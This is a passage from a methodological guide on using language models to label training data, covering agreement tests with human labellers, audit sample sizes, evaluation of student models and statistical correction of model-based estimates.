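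This version doesn't need the same people to label every example, so it suits crowd work, where each worker may label only a few. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 examples were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha among the human labellers is below 0.2, which would rule out the fact-checking data. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the labellers, so researchers interested in particular groups should test each group separately.

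### Agreement between models as a cheap screen

All these tests need human labels. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, looked for a check that needs almost none. They had six models do ten labelling tasks, such as rating summaries of computer code, and compared how well the best three agreed with each other and with people. The models tended to agree more with people on tasks where they agreed more with each other (rank correlation 0.65). Ahmed and colleagues suggest considering a model to replace one of the human labels on each example if agreement between models, measured by alpha, is above 0.5.

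| Task | People with people | Models with people | Models with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two functions have the same goal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Whether two summaries are similar | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Whether a summary is concise | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Whether a sentence states a cause | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Whether a change fixes a warning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Low agreement between models was a useful sign that they might not be able to replace people. People agreed strongly about whether a change to a program fixed a warning, but the models agreed with neither people nor each other. Comparing the models' labels would have revealed this with only a few hundred model labels. High agreement was less informative. The models agreed closely about which summaries were similar and which were concise, but they agreed much less with people on both questions.

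Shared mistakes probably explain some of these cases, and even models from different companies can share them. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers also graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger ones. A project that tests its labeller against another model's labels risks the same errors.

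### When a model estimates opinion better than a person

So far, models have been judged against human labels. But Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that when the right answer is a group's average opinion, a model can be closer to it than an individual member of the group.

Suppose 30% of women would find a comment toxic. One woman's answer is either 0 or 1, so its average squared error as an estimate of 0.3 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging k women's answers reduces this to 0.21/k. A model that always estimates 50% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but its squared error is 0.04, about the same as the error from averaging five women's answers.

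Amin and colleagues had language models and people predict what share of each target group would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They compared the predictions with the answers of at least 50 members of each group per comment. For women's opinions, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The models also predicted more accurately than the people given the same task.

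The model's advantage depends on the group being broad and human labels being few. In the example, ten women's answers would have an error of 0.021, which is lower than the model's. Asking the model more times doesn't reduce its bias. On a second dataset, a model's errors grew as the group became more specific or less common. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse, apparently because the models began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

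In an active learning loop, such an estimate could serve as a soft label. For example, the student model could be trained to predict that 30% of people would object to a comment. This argument doesn't apply when a label records a fact or a company's own rule, because the average opinion doesn't determine the right answer.

### Auditing the selected batches

A model that passes a test on randomly chosen examples may still do badly on the harder ones that a selection rule picks, so a project should check a random sample of each selected batch. The person checking should label the sample without seeing the model's answers, since it is easy to accept a plausible label from the model.

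The audit needs repeating because the student changes in every round and may start to select a different kind of example. Fang and colleagues warn that the labeller can change too, because companies may update a hosted model without notice. Having the model relabel a fixed sample can reveal feedback between rounds and will also reveal this kind of change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends never editing the sample and suggests 50 to 100 examples, including borderline ones, for a task with five criteria.

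### How many labels to check

If a person checks n labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the person finds some mistakes, a rough 95% margin on the measured error rate p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side.

| Labels checked | Mistakes found | Plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Below 5% |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 12% to 28% |
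| 385 | 77 | 16% to 24% |

Checking 385 labels is common because it guarantees a margin of error of five percentage points or less, whatever the error rate. *IncompeBench* (2026), a test collection for music search, used this number to check Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of how well songs matched a query. At the TikTok study's price of 8 cents per label, 385 checks cost about $31. The emergency physicians, who took five minutes per case, would need 32 hours for 385 checks and five hours for 60.

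Small audits can easily miss rare kinds of mistake. If one kind affects 2% of the labels, a random check of 60 labels has a 30% chance of missing it entirely. IncompeBench spread its checks across labels and types of query, and found that the model's most common mistake was to rate irrelevant songs as slightly relevant. A team can do the same with topics it is worried about, but to report an overall error rate, it must then weight each topic's results by how common the topic is.

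Repeated audits also give a labeller more chances to pass by luck. A labeller that is wrong 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 checks without a mistake, and a 25% chance of doing so at least once in six such audits. A team that stops checking after the first clean audit will therefore be too confident. If it plans six audits, it can divide the 5% risk by six, but then 60 clean checks only show that the error rate is below 7.7%.

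*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for teams that want to look at the results after every check. It sends people the examples whose human labels are hardest to predict, and its margins of error stay valid whenever the team stops. On votes between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels for a margin of five points either way, against 1,100 for the best alternative. A single planned audit needs at most 385 for the same margin, so being able to stop at any time more than doubled the number of labels needed.

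### Testing the student

An audit measures the quality of the training labels, but evaluating the student model requires a separate test set. People label this set, and its texts come from those the student will handle in practice, not from the selected batches. Fang and colleagues add that the test examples must stay out of the prompts and the training data. They also recommend including enough examples of each class, since a random sample may contain very few from a rare class.

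The most direct test is to train two student models on the same selected examples, one with human labels and one with the language model's, as Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok study did with its 3,800 comments. A project can do this with its first few hundred labels, before deciding whether humans or the model should label the rest. It should train each student several times, because chance can move the scores by a point or two. It should also compare false alarms and misses in each class, as well as the overall score.

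Detecting a small difference between students takes a large test set. Suppose the two students give different answers on 60 of 500 yes-or-no test examples, and the human-taught student is right on 35 of those. It leads by two percentage points, but the margin of error is three points either way, so the model-taught student could be just as accurate or five points worse. If a loss of five points would matter, the project needs more test examples before it switches to the model's labels.

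### Correcting an estimate without correcting the labels

Some projects only need an estimate, such as the share of 10,000 comments that are hostile, and don't need to train a student model. Researchers can then use a small human-labelled sample to correct the estimate for the language model's mistakes.

Suppose the model marks 28% of the comments as hostile. People check a random 500 of them and find 40 false alarms and 15 misses, so the model has overcounted by 25 in 500, or five points. The corrected estimate is 23%, with a margin of about 2.9 points either way. The 500 human labels alone would have given a margin of 3.7 points.

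Gligorić and colleagues improve on this by asking the model how confident it is and having people check more of the examples it is likely to get wrong. If an example had a one in ten chance of being checked, its correction counts ten times, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The method also gives the model's labels less weight when they are unhelpful. In five estimation tasks, it needed at least 25% fewer human labels than an estimate from human labels alone. On the global warming headlines, it corrected the relationship that GPT-4o's labels had reversed.

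The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels. In the example, we know the model overcounted by about five points, but not which of the 9,500 unchecked comments it mislabelled. A student trained on those comments would still learn the model's mistakes. Gligorić and colleagues' formula can also fit a logistic regression, so a very simple student could in principle benefit from it. But their guarantee requires a convex loss, which has no local minimum worse than the global one, and the loss of a neural network such as BERT isn't convex.
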